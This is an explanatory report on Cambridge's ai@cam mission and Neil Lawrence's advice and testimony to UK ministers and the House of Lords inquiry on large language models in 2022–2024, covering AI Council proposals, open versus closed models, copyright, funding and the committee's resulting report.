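# ai@cam's evidence to the UK Parliament on artificial intelligence and large language models

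## ai@cam, parliamentary committees and the advice of 2022 and early 2023

ai@cam is the University of Cambridge's mission on artificial intelligence (AI). It pays for research projects that pair AI specialists with people from other fields, trains researchers to use AI, and runs a Policy Lab that briefs government departments. Its people have also given evidence to committees of the UK Parliament, notably in the House of Lords inquiry into large language models in 2023 and 2024. A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces and analyses language.

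Some of the evidence attributed to ai@cam came from other sources. Its chair, Neil Lawrence, also spoke and wrote on his own behalf, and he belonged to the AI Council, the expert body that advised the government on AI from 2019 until July 2023. The Council made the most detailed of the early proposals.

### The Cambridge mission

Lawrence, Cambridge's DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, and Jessica Montgomery, now ai@cam's director, led the review that created ai@cam. They canvassed the university's researchers in the winter of 2021 and the spring of 2022 and published the results that April as ai@cam's *Building Cambridge's AI capabilities* (2022). Much of the review concerned problems within the university. Academic careers rewarded work inside a single discipline, the administration moved too slowly for outside partners, and companies struggled to approach the university without a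 personal contact. ai@cam was to build collaborations across disciplines, involve affected communities in designing research, make room for quick pilot projects and improve teaching. Its work with Parliament comes under its fifth function, connecting Cambridge's expertise to national priorities.

Lawrence and Montgomery announced the mission on 29 April 2022 in ai@cam's *AI needs to serve people, science, and society* (2022). They complained that enthusiasts presented AI as a universal remedy, when its risks and benefits fell unevenly across society. Lawrence remained suspicious of grand claims in later advice.

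ai@cam had barely started work when the AI Council was drafting its papers in late 2022 and early 2023. Its launch notice described it as still "in development" (ai@cam, 2022), and its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) counts 2025–26 as its third year of operation, which makes 2023–24 the first.

Lawrence and Montgomery do most of the speaking for ai@cam. Lawrence is its public face, and Next Frontier AI's *Neil Lawrence, DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, University of Cambridge* (2026) calls him its academic lead. According to her biography on ai@cam's site, Montgomery was a Senior Clerk at the House of Commons, where she managed inquiries and advised several committees, including Science and Technology, before building up the Royal Society's policy work on AI.

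### How a select committee inquiry runs

A select committee is a group of members of one House of Parliament that investigates a subject, takes evidence and publishes a report. Each government department has a Commons committee that examines its spending, policies and administration. UK Parliament's *Select Committees* explains that Lords committees investigate specialist subjects rather than shadowing departments, and have more time to spend on them. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (the Lords committee) ran the inquiry into LLMs.

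An inquiry usually opens with a call for evidence, which sets out the committee's questions and a deadline. Anyone may reply. A submission that the committee accepts and publishes is written evidence, and it carries a reference number such as LLM0053. The committee then invites witnesses to a hearing, normally in public, and publishes a transcript of their answers as oral evidence. According to the House of Commons (2022) guidance for witnesses, committees often choose people whose submissions interested them but also invite others to fill gaps, so a witness may not have submitted written evidence. Under the same guidance, being named at the back of a report does not mean that a contributor endorses its conclusions.

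After the hearings, the committee usually publishes a report with recommendations, and the government promises to respond within two months. Ministers often take longer, according to *Select committees*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. In the LLM inquiry, the deadline for submissions was 5 September 2023 and hearings ran until 28 November, followed by a report and a government response (UK Parliament, *Large language models*).

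According to House of Commons guidance, a committee "can't require anyone to act". Its formal power to summon people and papers does not extend to ministers, and the Institute for Government doubts that committees could enforce it against anyone else who refused. Committees rely on publicity and persuasion. A witness has to persuade the committee before the committee can try to persuade the government, whereas the AI Council's job was to advise ministers directly.

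### The AI Council's memo of December 2022

The Council had no statutory powers. Its members, who included Lawrence, came from universities, public bodies and companies such as BT, Mastercard and the AI laboratory DeepMind. The UK government's page *AI Council* states that they represented themselves and not their employers.

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the AI Council wrote a three-page memo for ministers, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022). The surviving copy is marked "Draft". The Council wanted the government to build "national and sovereign capability" in LLMs, meaning models or facilities that the state controls rather than merely rents from foreign companies. Otherwise, it argued, Britain would hand a strategically important technology to overseas firms and fall further behind each year.

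Part of the case was that LLMs could help public services by tutoring pupils, pulling together scattered medical records for doctors and answering citizens' questions about government. Security received as much space. The Council thought hostile states were probably already using LLMs for disinformation, and it expected new threats within two to five years, such as models that scan software for weaknesses and write the code to exploit them. It expected little help from open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because it thought they would develop much more slowly than the best systems. British universities didn't have the computing power to compete, and start-ups in the country were short of long-term capital.

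The actual requests were milder than the argument for them. The Council asked the government to:

- prepare the public sector to be an early and demanding customer for existing LLMs;
- use procurement and partnerships to build up private companies;
- lead an international conversation on regulation;
- bring universities, firms and public bodies together on the next generation of models.

It closed by recommending an examination of the options, an account of the risks of doing nothing, and a plan. It named no sum of money, but reported the view of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, that the work would need a large computing resource and new doctoral training.

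The Council proposed that the government develop programmes with applied AI companies that were British "founded, headquartered and owned". Marc Warner, a Council member, ran such a company, Faculty. This passage deserves a sceptical reading because the memo's case for procurement came partly from potential suppliers, though that does not make the advice wrong, and a council of practitioners will always include people with commercial interests.

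### The April 2023 paper and the proving ground

Lawrence then led a subgroup of the Council that expanded the memo into a longer briefing. The subgroup included Warner, Council chair Tabitha Goldstaub, and the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Nick Jennings. The AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) widened the subject to foundation models, which include LLMs. Developers train these models on very large bodies of unlabelled data and can then adapt them to many tasks.

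The subgroup asked for two things. It wanted the government to press on with policies it had already adopted on research, skills, data and regulation, and it wanted a national capability with seven functions:

- scrutinise: test rigorously what foundation models can and cannot do, in a "proving ground";
- steward: build responsible practice and common standards into their development;
- grow: strengthen British companies through procurement and partnerships;
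- promote: encourage use where society needs it, with the public sector as an early customer;
- innovate: provide infrastructure for open research;
- collaborate: work with international partners;
- secure: guarantee access to the capabilities that national security depends on.

The word "sovereign", prominent in December, no longer appears. The government could own what was critical, get access to other things through private firms, and share the rest with allies.

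The proving ground is the most original idea in either document. The subgroup took it from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which the United States set up in 1915 because it feared losing its early lead in flight to the European powers then at war. By the Second World War, NACA was testing each new aircraft in wind tunnels and in flight at Langley Field, Virginia, before it was deployed. Its test pilots worked beside its engineers, who researched the faults found in flight. NACA did not build aircraft, and the subgroup wanted the same division of labour for AI. Private companies would build the models, while researchers at a well-funded national centre would test them and work with engineers from industry and government on the problems that arise in applying AI to national priorities.

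This is a more modest aim than building a British rival to ChatGPT, and more plausible for a country that, by the Council's own account, was behind. But the analogy is weak because the American state was buying the warplanes that NACA tested and could insist on seeing them first. A British proving ground would have needed foreign companies to hand over their models, and the subgroup proposed no power to make them. It also didn't describe the AI equivalent of a wind tunnel. NACA itself took until 1941 to set out what counted as satisfactory flying qualities in an aeroplane.

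The subgroup also did not say how much its proposal would cost, asking only for "substantial resource". The figures it quoted were an estimate of $5–12 million for training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and the £900 million that the government had promised in its 2023 budget for computing capacity in general.

In March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, and on 24 April it announced £100 million in initial funding (UK government, 2023). A summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) quoted ministers as promising to build the UK's "'sovereign' national capabilities", which is close to the wording of the December memo. The Council may well have had some influence, but ChatGPT had given ministers plenty of other reasons to act. On 26 April Council members offered the taskforce their support, according to minutes of the AI Council (2023). Lawrence had sent his apologies,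 and the minutes record no discussion of his subgroup's paper.

Lawrence's research group says that Cambridge contributed substantially to both documents, and Goldstaub had been an external reviewer of ai@cam's founding review, but both are the Council's papers. *Generative AI*, a policy brief on the subject that ai@cam published under its own name that October, made a different argument. Glenster and Gilbert (2023) thought it unrealistic for the UK to lead in building foundation models.

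### The White Paper, Lawrence's letter and the case against

The government published its plan for regulating AI, the AI White Paper, in March 2023. It left AI to existing regulators, each in its own field, rather than creating a new one, and gave them five shared principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Central government would support them by assessing risks across sectors, scanning for new developments and monitoring how the system worked. The Competition and Markets Authority soon acted on the plan. Its *AI Foundation Models* (2023) opened a review of the market for foundation models on 4 May.

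By then the public debate had turned to larger risks from AI. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute argued that the laboratories were racing to build minds that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, also American, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, after which Lawrence's professorship is named.

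A week later Lawrence (2023) wrote to Chloe Smith, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. He had "become concerned at the steer which the wider public debate has now taken", and he wanted ministers to stay with practical measures already under way: the Online Safety Bill, a bill on competition in digital markets, data intermediaries (organisations that manage data on other people's behalf), and a standard under which public bodies disclose their use of algorithms. He strongly supported the White Paper's approach of empowering existing regulators while watching for new problems. He welcomed debate on improving it, but warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats".

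Lawrence signed as interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, and as a member of the AI Council. His signature also listed his posts at Cambridge, Sheffield and the Turing Institute, but not ai@cam.

The one-page letter is about where ministers should put their attention, and it does not try to show that the extinction warnings were false. It leaves open whether regulators organised by sector can deal with a danger that lies in the model itself, before anyone uses it in a hospital or a bank. Lawrence proposed monitoring for emerging issues, which will satisfy only those who expect such issues to emerge slowly. His own subgroup had gone further in April, when it proposed testing models before deployment. On that point it was closer to the people giving the warnings than the letter suggests.

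The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* called for regulation that "goes well beyond existing proposals" and would still attract talent and firms. It also recommended that the foundation model taskforce report directly to the prime minister and that the government dissolve the AI Council.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was moving towards a similar view on safety. In the UK government's 18 June announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he said the country owed it to its children and grandchildren to make sure AI developed safely, and he praised Hogarth's taskforce as the means of doing so.

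### The end of the AI Council

The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. On 7 July, the UK government published a notice, *AI Council* (2023), thanking the members and explaining that their terms were ending. A wider group of expert advisers, covering AI among other subjects, would take over and complement the taskforce, whose work the notice now described as "AI safety and research". Members had served fixed terms of up to three years, but that does not explain why ministers appointed no successors. The White Paper had given some warning by promising to review the Council's role.

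Hall, who had worked with Lawrence on the April paper, was uneasy about the change of direction. She told a UK parliamentary committee that the main focus had shifted away from much of the 2021 national AI strategy, on which the Council had advised, to the safety of "frontier models". The government had by then renamed Hogarth's team the Frontier AI Taskforce.

The government disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September without a public announcement. The Record, a news site, associated the board with the "more pragmatic issues" in AI, in contrast to the taskforce's concerns. Lawrence, the board's interim chair, said of the decision that "there was no conversation with me" (Computer Weekly, 2023). He thus lost both of the government advisory roles under which he had signed the June letter around the time he appeared before the Lords committee. He and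 Hogarth were witnesses there on 12 September, according to the transcript of the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). By 26 October, the advisers who were to replace the AI Council had still not been appointed. Paul Scully, a minister, said that day that the department "will be establishing" the group (Parallel Parliament, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023).

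## Neil Lawrence's testimony to the House of Lords, September 2023

The Lords committee opened its LLM inquiry with a hearing on 12 September 2023. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, wanted the witnesses to focus on the next three years and to judge whether the AI White Paper was the right approach. Lawrence and Hogarth appeared with Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, and Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a UK-based company that releases open models.

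UK Parliament's corrected transcript records that when Stowell asked the witnesses which organisations they represented, Lawrence gave his Cambridge post and added: "I am not representing that organisation. I am speaking independently." The same day, ai@cam's *'A moment of steerage' for AI technologies* (2023) announced the committee's invitation to Lawrence and quoted him, but left out his disclaimer. It did not claim that he had spoken for ai@cam, so the testimony counts as his own.

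### The human analogue machine

Lawrence told the peers that he was uncomfortable with the term "artificial intelligence". He said it dated from a time when many people expected to solve every problem from first principles, through logic. Machine learning belongs to an empirical tradition, in which researchers use data and see what works. It makes mistakes that come from its data, which for an LLM is human writing. But people assume that its output must be correct, because both approaches run on digital computers, which work by logic.

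Lawrence preferred to call an LLM a "human analogue machine". He compared it to the MONIAC, a machine in the Science Museum that represents the UK economy with flowing water. The operator changes a tax rate and watches the tanks fill. In his account, an LLM contains quantities that behave like parts of human thought, which it acquired from what people have written.

The comparison with the MONIAC explains how a chatbot can sound human and still be wrong, but it is less helpful for understanding how an LLM works internally. The MONIAC's builder chose every pipe and knew what each tank represented, whereas nobody designed an LLM's internal quantities, and researchers struggle to interpret them. Lawrence also moved quickly from the modest claim that developers had built something that reconstructs human language to the much larger claim that they had built "a simulation of the human mind".

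Hogarth thought it was a mistake to see these models as useful only for language, since researchers had also used them to operate software tools and model proteins. Asked whether the technology was overhyped, he called it "underhyped". He said the computing power used for a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years and might grow by another factor of a million in the next ten.

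Lawrence would not give a forecast. He had brought a 3D-printed copy of a clay tablet from the ancient city of Nippur, which recorded corn yields much as a spreadsheet would, and he compared software engineers to the scribes who once controlled writing. He said LLMs might let others, such as a car-parts manufacturer in Rotherham or the National Health Service (NHS), do without the scribes, but these organisations might also miss out while propagandists got hold of the technology. Most of the later differences between Hogarth and Lawrence arose because Hogarth was mainly asking how powerful the models would become, while Lawrence was mainly asking who would control them.

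### Open or closed, advertising or subscription

Lawrence called this the "moment of steerage" and saw two main choices: whether models would be open or closed, and whether companies would earn money from advertising or subscriptions.

Lawrence could see both sides of the debate over open and closed models. Open-source software had allowed Google to compete with Microsoft, and he thought the large technology companies now wanted closed systems because they did not want to be disrupted in turn. He warned of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they govern instead of the public. But he accepted that bad actors could misuse open models. He recalled a similar argument in the early days of the internet over whether to let the public have strong security tools. There were defence reasons to withhold them, but nobody could have traded safely online without them.

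Lawrence was firmer about business models. He said advertising had been harmless for a long time, but at the scale of the internet it gave companies a reason to focus on keeping people engaged rather than on what they really wanted. Simple algorithms designed to keep people engaged had produced echo chambers that nobody had planned. He argued that a company funded by subscriptions would have more interest in serving its customers well over the longer term.

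Lawrence mentioned that the choices could be combined but did not work the combinations through. His reasoning, together with what Hogarth and Brooks said about open models, suggests what each would reward:

- Closed, with advertising: the developer earns more the longer people stay, and outsiders cannot examine the model to see what keeps them there. This comes closest to the social media that Lawrence was complaining about.
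- Closed, with subscriptions: the developer has to keep customers satisfied. It also gains by making it hard for them to leave, and has little reason to serve anyone who cannot pay.
- Open, with advertising: a rival can offer the same model with fewer advertisements, so the money goes to whoever already has a large audience. Hogarth pointed out that Google had developed Android as a way of catching up with Apple.
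- Open, with subscriptions: customers pay for hosting, adaptation and support, which rewards the specialised tools that Brooks wanted to see. Recovering the cost of the original training is harder. Brooks put that cost at something like $100 million for GPT-4.

Hogarth gave the fullest account of the trade-off between open and closed models. Closed models are opaque. Lawrence had made the common remark that LLMs are trained on the whole internet, but Hogarth disputed this, saying that nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 was trained on. Closed models also help the leading firms extend their lead, and they raise the question of whether a government should send taxpayers' data to an American supplier. But a closed model has something like an off switch, while an open model can't be recalled once its developer has released it. Criminals had already adapted open image generators to produce child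 sexual abuse material. Openness also speeds up the whole field, which is dangerous if capabilities are already ahead of safety.

Brooks replied that the country would have both kinds. He said open models let a hospital inspect a system before using it and keep its data in-house, and let small firms build on them without paying for training. He divided the risks by who should deal with them. Sector regulators should set minimum standards for a chatbot that gives financial advice, and the developers of the largest models should have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Deliberate misuse needed safeguards at several points, from the model to the social media platform. His employer's business depended on open release, but he conceded that when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds the product, it may not be clear who is responsible for preventing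 harm.

The disagreement depends on whether a mistake can be undone, and Hogarth was more convincing on that point. Lawrence's comparison with security tools is weaker than it seems, because encryption mainly protects the person using it, while someone can use a model against other people. Lawrence was more convincing about the alternative, which was to back large technology companies. By his account, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had argued that this was the only way forward. Lawrence called the result "autocracy by the back door" and said that a democracy would have to look for other solutions even if Schmidt were right.

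Stowell finished by asking whether there would ever be a British sovereign LLM. Hogarth called it an open question. Adapting an older open model might achieve something similar for much less than the $100 million a new one would cost.

ChatGPT has begun to carry advertising since Lawrence raised his worry about it. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that OpenAI would introduce the advertisements, and they had reached the UK by 11 August, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of that month they were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that the company aims for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

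OpenAI sells both advertisements and subscriptions. The trade site PPC Land notes that customers on OpenAI's Plus and Pro plans see no advertisements, while free users can refuse them in return for fewer messages a day. Lawrence had imagined a choice between kinds of company, but OpenAI applies the two business models to different customers. It says that advertisements do not change ChatGPT's answers and that it "does not optimize for time spent". Lawrence's point was about incentives, and revenue figures show how much OpenAI could gain by breaking that promise, though not whether it keeps it.

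### Who stands behind a text

Lord Hall asked whether hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make with apparent confidence, were fixable or inherent. "The jury is out on that," Lawrence replied, then turned to how readers would decide what to believe. He described the internet of 2006 as land with lakes of misinformation that people could avoid, and said it was becoming a sea of misinformation with islands of information.

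Lawrence gave Wikipedia as an example of an island. Most people now rely on it because dedicated editors follow established procedures, although people had predicted it would be the end of truth. AI companies also rely on it for training data. Lawrence expected readers to return to brands and publishers that stand by what they publish. He expected individuals to stand by their own writing too, including text produced with a computer's help.

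Lawrence drew on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose Reith lectures, *A Question of Trust*, he called the most important lectures on AI he had heard. He took from them the lesson that procedures cannot replace trust. He told the committee that he was wearing his dead brother's jacket, something a large language model could never say. He said his evidence rested on his work and his standing in society. He therefore argued that AI should support people who make consequential decisions, not replace them.

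This argument is persuasive about experts and newspapers, which have reputations to lose. But reputation offers little protection against people who publish anonymously and do not care about theirs, such as the Internet Research Agency, which Lawrence cited for spreading fake information during a US election. Wikipedia is also an awkward example to use alongside O'Neill, because few of its readers could name an editor and they largely trust its procedure.

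Brooks was more hopeful about procedures. He said that society certifies doctors and lawyers without demanding that they never be wrong, and that regulators could likewise require an AI system to reach a minimum level of reliability. He admitted that good tests of reliability did not yet exist.

Lawrence also dismissed watermarking, which puts a detectable mark in AI output. He thought it "very unlikely that people will watermark stuff that devalues it". Evidence at the same hearing made this doubtful as a prediction about companies. Brooks said that Stability AI already tagged images made on its own platform, and that the White House would announce within hours that the company had signed voluntary commitments covering such tags. In 2024 Google began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot, and the European Union passed the AI Act, which requires developers to mark synthetic text, images,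 audio and video in a form that machines can detect.

His prediction seems more accurate for users. Someone who wants to pass off machine-written text as human can choose an open model that adds no watermark, or reword the text until the watermark is gone. Watermarks therefore work best on text from people who aren't trying to hide its origin, and a reader can conclude very little from a missing one.

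### Reading and copying

Baroness Fraser, a board member of the British Library, asked about copyright. Lawrence referred her to a paper by his colleague Sylvie Delacroix. Copyright arrived with the printing press and depends on a distinction between reading, which anyone may do, and copying, which requires permission. Lawrence said that with LLMs this distinction was "absolutely in tatters". A developer has to copy a text to train on it, but the purpose is closer to reading, since the model learns patterns of language and fact and usually does not reproduce the text.

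Delacroix's paper also covers the human right of access to culture. Lawrence recalled a talk she gave in the Natural History Museum, where children were looking round for free. He asked what it would mean if companies absorbed all of human culture into their models, restricted access to them and paid nothing back. He proposed no new law, but pointed to data intermediaries as part of an answer. He feared that the national data strategy, which was meant to encourage them, had stalled.

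Brooks compared training to reading. He said that models learn to read and write from their data rather than storing it, although they can sometimes recall material that appeared very often. He believed that the American fair use doctrine protected training. Stability AI let artists exclude their work from future training and had received about 165 million such requests. He warned that developers would train their models elsewhere if Britain forced them into a licensing scheme.

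Those 165 million requests suggest that many rights holders did not regard training as a kind of reading. An opt-out also requires them to find out who is using their work and then object. Lord Kamall raised the opposite problem, that a model trained only on permitted data might be biased. Brooks agreed, but Stowell had to cut the discussion short because a minister was speaking in the Chamber. She promised a separate session on copyright.

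### Experts in the centre or in the teams

Hogarth said the Frontier AI Taskforce was meant to give the state enough expertise that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework" on safety. He had hired ten people with experience of the most advanced models, competing with firms that offered ten times the pay. They would begin with national security, testing whether models could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

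Baroness Harding objected that the taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and said that guardrails would need more than one discipline. Hogarth replied that the urgent dangers came first and public services would follow. He also pointed out that the board included a family doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) partly supports both of them. Most of the board came from AI research or national security, but the taskforce had also recruited the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to help it study the social effects of models.

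Lawrence supported the taskforce, and said that he had pressed for projects with backing at the top of government. His doubts concerned absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to take in and use ideas from outside. At Amazon, where he had worked on the supply chain, machine-learning specialists worked with the teams who owned a problem. Otherwise, he said, people deployed things that did not work. The alternative, a central unit, builds up deep expertise quickly but has trouble spreading it through the rest of the organisation, so much depends on which projects it picks. A group he had convened for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had suggested working with government call centres.

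He also wondered why security work was not in the Ministry of Defence, since the equivalent American task force sat in the defence department. He wanted Britain to work closely with Canada, because the United States could ignore either country alone. He also wanted it to work closely with the US, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

A central unit is a sensible place to test models for dangerous capabilities, which takes rare skills and access to secrets, but it is poorly placed to improve a call centre. The government soon separated the two tasks. On 2 November Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, told Stowell in a letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), that the taskforce was becoming the AI Safety Institute. Under the plan in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute kept the safety research, while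 officials in the department continued to look for new uses of AI in public services. That let the institute concentrate on testing, but it left others to solve Lawrence's problem of how to spread expertise.

### The spending figures

Lawrence was "a little annoyed" to hear that government lacked expertise. He said he had advised it for seven years and was at the frontier of the technology. (He described this as employment by DSIT, which a note in the transcript corrects. The department was only seven months old, and his work for the AI Council had been unpaid.) He thought the taskforce was getting too much attention for its size. It had £100 million over five years, by his account, while UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, spent about £7 billion a year. The media had hardly mentioned existing investments, such as a £30 million centre for responsible AI.

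Official figures mostly strengthen the contrast. BEIS (2022), the business department that then oversaw UKRI, had allocated the agency £8.37 billion for 2023–24. The five-year term is doubtful, however, because the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gives no period for the money. UKRI also pays for every science, from medicine to astronomy, so its whole budget should not be counted as AI funding. Lawrence answered that AI would affect all of those sciences.

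Lawrence was wrong about funding for quantum technology. He told the committee that it was getting £900 million over ten years, which he believed was more than AI received. The UK government's *National Quantum Strategy* (2023) puts the ten-year programme that began in 2014 at £1 billion, and promises £2.5 billion for the ten years from 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer that October, the minister Viscount Camrose (2023) put government investment in AI since 2014 at more than £2.5 billion. That is well over twice the quantum figure for roughly the same years, although the answer refers to "the AI ecosystem", which may cover a good deal.

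Lawrence would have had a better case if he had compared commitments for future funding. The new AI commitments that Camrose listed for 2023 total about £1.3 billion, including £900 million for computing facilities, while quantum research was newly promised £2.5 billion over a decade.

He also expected AI to overtake quantum, and it is ahead in current budgets. UKRI plans to spend £1.58 billion on targeted AI programmes between 2026 and 2030, compared with £1.01 billion on quantum technologies. The imbalance that annoyed him has narrowed but is still large. DSIT (2025) plans to give £60 million in 2026–27 to the AI Security Institute, the taskforce's successor, and about 150 times as much to UKRI.

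## What the House of Lords report took from the evidence, 2024 and after

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published the inquiry's report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024. The committee had heard 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. It had also met small businesses, visited Google and University College London, and taken technical advice from Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist. The committee's main complaint was that the government had moved too far towards a narrow view of AI safety and away from competition, commercial opportunity and more immediate harms. Lawrence's name appears in four of the report's 259 paragraphs and in one footnote.

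An appendix lists everyone who gave evidence and marks whether they did so in person, in writing or both. It lists Lawrence as an oral witness only, under his Cambridge professorship, and does not include ai@cam. The closest match is Cambridge Language Sciences, another body at the university, whose submission (LLM0053) the committee cited in a footnote to a passage on educating users and making AI explainable and accountable.

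Of the four witnesses at the first hearing, only Lawrence had no written submission to support his oral evidence. The Turing Institute and Stability AI both sent written evidence, as did DSIT, which housed Hogarth's taskforce. The lack of a submission may be one reason the committee used Lawrence's phrases more than his proposals.

### The passages that name Lawrence

The committee cited Lawrence only on Q3, one of the eleven questions his panel answered. It did not use his evidence on trust, copyright or the spread of expertise through government.

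In the opening chapter of its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited Lawrence's belief that governments had a rare moment of "steerage", then adopted the word: "Getting this steerage right will be difficult." It warned against acting too early with the example of an 1865 law that required someone to walk in front of motor cars with a red flag, and against acting too late with the example of seat belts, which date from 1885 but which drivers did not have to wear until 1983. Lawrence had used "steerage" to refer to two choices, one between open and closed models and the other between advertising and subscriptions. The committee gave a chapter to the first and made no recommendation about the second.

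That chapter quotes Lawrence on how open-source software allowed Google to compete with Microsoft. The committee recommended that the government make market competition "an explicit policy objective" (paragraph 41). Lawrence's example supports this, but the wording came from Brooks, who had asked for the same status for "open innovation and competition in AI". Brooks argued that earlier inaction had left the world with one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers. The Competition and Markets Authority had also concluded that the market needed both open and closed models at the frontier.

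The committee dropped the half of Brooks's request that favoured open models. It wanted ministers to avoid stifling low-risk open models, without favouring them over closed ones.

Lawrence's warning of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" appears between similar warnings from two organisations. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, feared a "government-protected cartel" of large AI businesses, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thought that those businesses would use their wealth to influence the rules. Andreessen Horowitz has investments to protect, so it probably helped the committee that an academic made the same point, even though his chair is named after DeepMind.

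The committee then recommended stronger safeguards in DSIT and the regulators (paragraph 49). It suggested that officials could measure how new rules affect competition, consult publicly on technical standards, and have outsiders challenge their policies. It drew these ideas from sources other than ai@cam, including the Ministry of Defence's use of "red teaming", in which people attack a plan to find its weaknesses.

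The chapter on risk cites Lawrence's warning that mass use of LLMs could cause unforeseen social harms, as social media had. The committee asked the AI Safety Institute to find ways of identifying and reducing such harms, and wanted the government to include them in a register of AI risks. The chapter also cites the charity Sense about Science, which warned that competition was pushing firms to adopt LLMs before adequate safeguards existed, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, who doubted that anyone could measure complex social problems reliably. The three remaining chapters, on other countries, regulation and copyright, do not mention Lawrence.

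### The AI Council's papers

The committee also cited the AI Council's two papers, although neither was evidence to the inquiry. The footnotes link to copies on the website of Lawrence's research group.

The report used the December 2022 memo in a passage on spin-outs, companies that academics set up to commercialise their research. It cited the memo in support of the point that public money would achieve the most if it helped ventures that meet public needs, for example in education and healthcare. Most of the argument came from two other people. Nathan Benaich, an investor, described the UK's long-standing difficulty in supporting and keeping spin-outs, and Jeremy Silver, head of the innovation agency Digital Catapult, wanted better routes to commercial success. The committee recommended more accelerator schemes, starting with areas of public benefit (paragraph 94).

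The April 2023 paper had more influence, because it bears on the committee's proposal for a sovereign LLM. The committee compared three ways for the government to get a model of its own:

- buy a commercial model off the shelf, which is quick and cheap but leaves the government dependent on the supplier and with little oversight of safety, bias and privacy;
- build one from scratch, which gives more control but requires expensive and risky research to which government is poorly suited;
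- commission a developer to build one to the government's standards, and run it on secure government computers.

The committee preferred the third option and cited the Council's paper in support. It also drew on the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose*, which argued that a domestic capability would reduce reliance on outside suppliers. The research group Epoch put the cost at $300–600 million to build and maintain the infrastructure, or perhaps $40–100 million to rent enough computing power to train a model. The committee recommended only that the government explore the options and their feasibility (paragraph 107).

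In the main text, the committee credited the Council by name for only one idea, the proving ground. In its conclusions, the committee turned this into a suggestion that the government "might" open high-end facilities to researchers and companies working on national priorities, and left out both the testing and the comparison with aircraft testing.

In a separate chapter on testing, the committee went further than the Council. It called for compulsory safety tests for the riskiest and most powerful models, and for powers to suspend a release or recall a model, which the Council's plan lacked. The committee cited neither Lawrence nor the Council here. It argued that voluntary agreements were fragile because the people who made them could be replaced overnight, as the recent turmoil at OpenAI had shown.

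### Conclusions that agree with Lawrence but came from others

Lawrence had written to ministers in June 2023 to complain about the direction of the AI debate. The committee's call for a "rebalance" (paragraphs 80–81) sounds much like his letter, but the committee did not cite it. Wendy Hall told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai added that the skills needed for AI safety often come from building commercial models, so a country that neglected its industry would weaken its safety work too. Hall had helped to write the Council's April paper, so she probably brought some of the Council's outlook to the committee.

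The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, disagreed, saying the government's work had stayed balanced even if the rhetoric had changed. Camrose, the minister, told the committee that the government had disbanded the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation because it needed more agility. He said it had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

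The committee also urged the government to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers to the AI Safety Institute (paragraph 82). This fits ai@cam's belief in combining disciplines, but Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, had raised the matter herself at the first hearing.

Like Lawrence, the committee supported the AI White Paper. Drawing on evidence it had gathered itself, it criticised the slow arrival of the central teams meant to help regulators (paragraphs 195–196). In November 2023, eight months after the White Paper, a witness from Ofcom, the communications regulator, still did not know what form the support would take. DSIT had 23 people working on it. The committee wrote to ten regulators about their staff and found that the Equality and Human Rights Commission had no specialists in AI governance, while the medicines regulator had one and a half posts.

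The committee's view of the danger of human extinction was close to Lawrence's warning against "simplistic narratives". It called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and judged it highly likely that no such risk would materialise within a decade. Its evidence does not justify that much confidence. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed about the long-term likelihood. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who gave evidence, could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to overcome the shortcomings of current systems. McLean confirmed that there were no agreed warning signs even for lesser catastrophes.

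### Copyright

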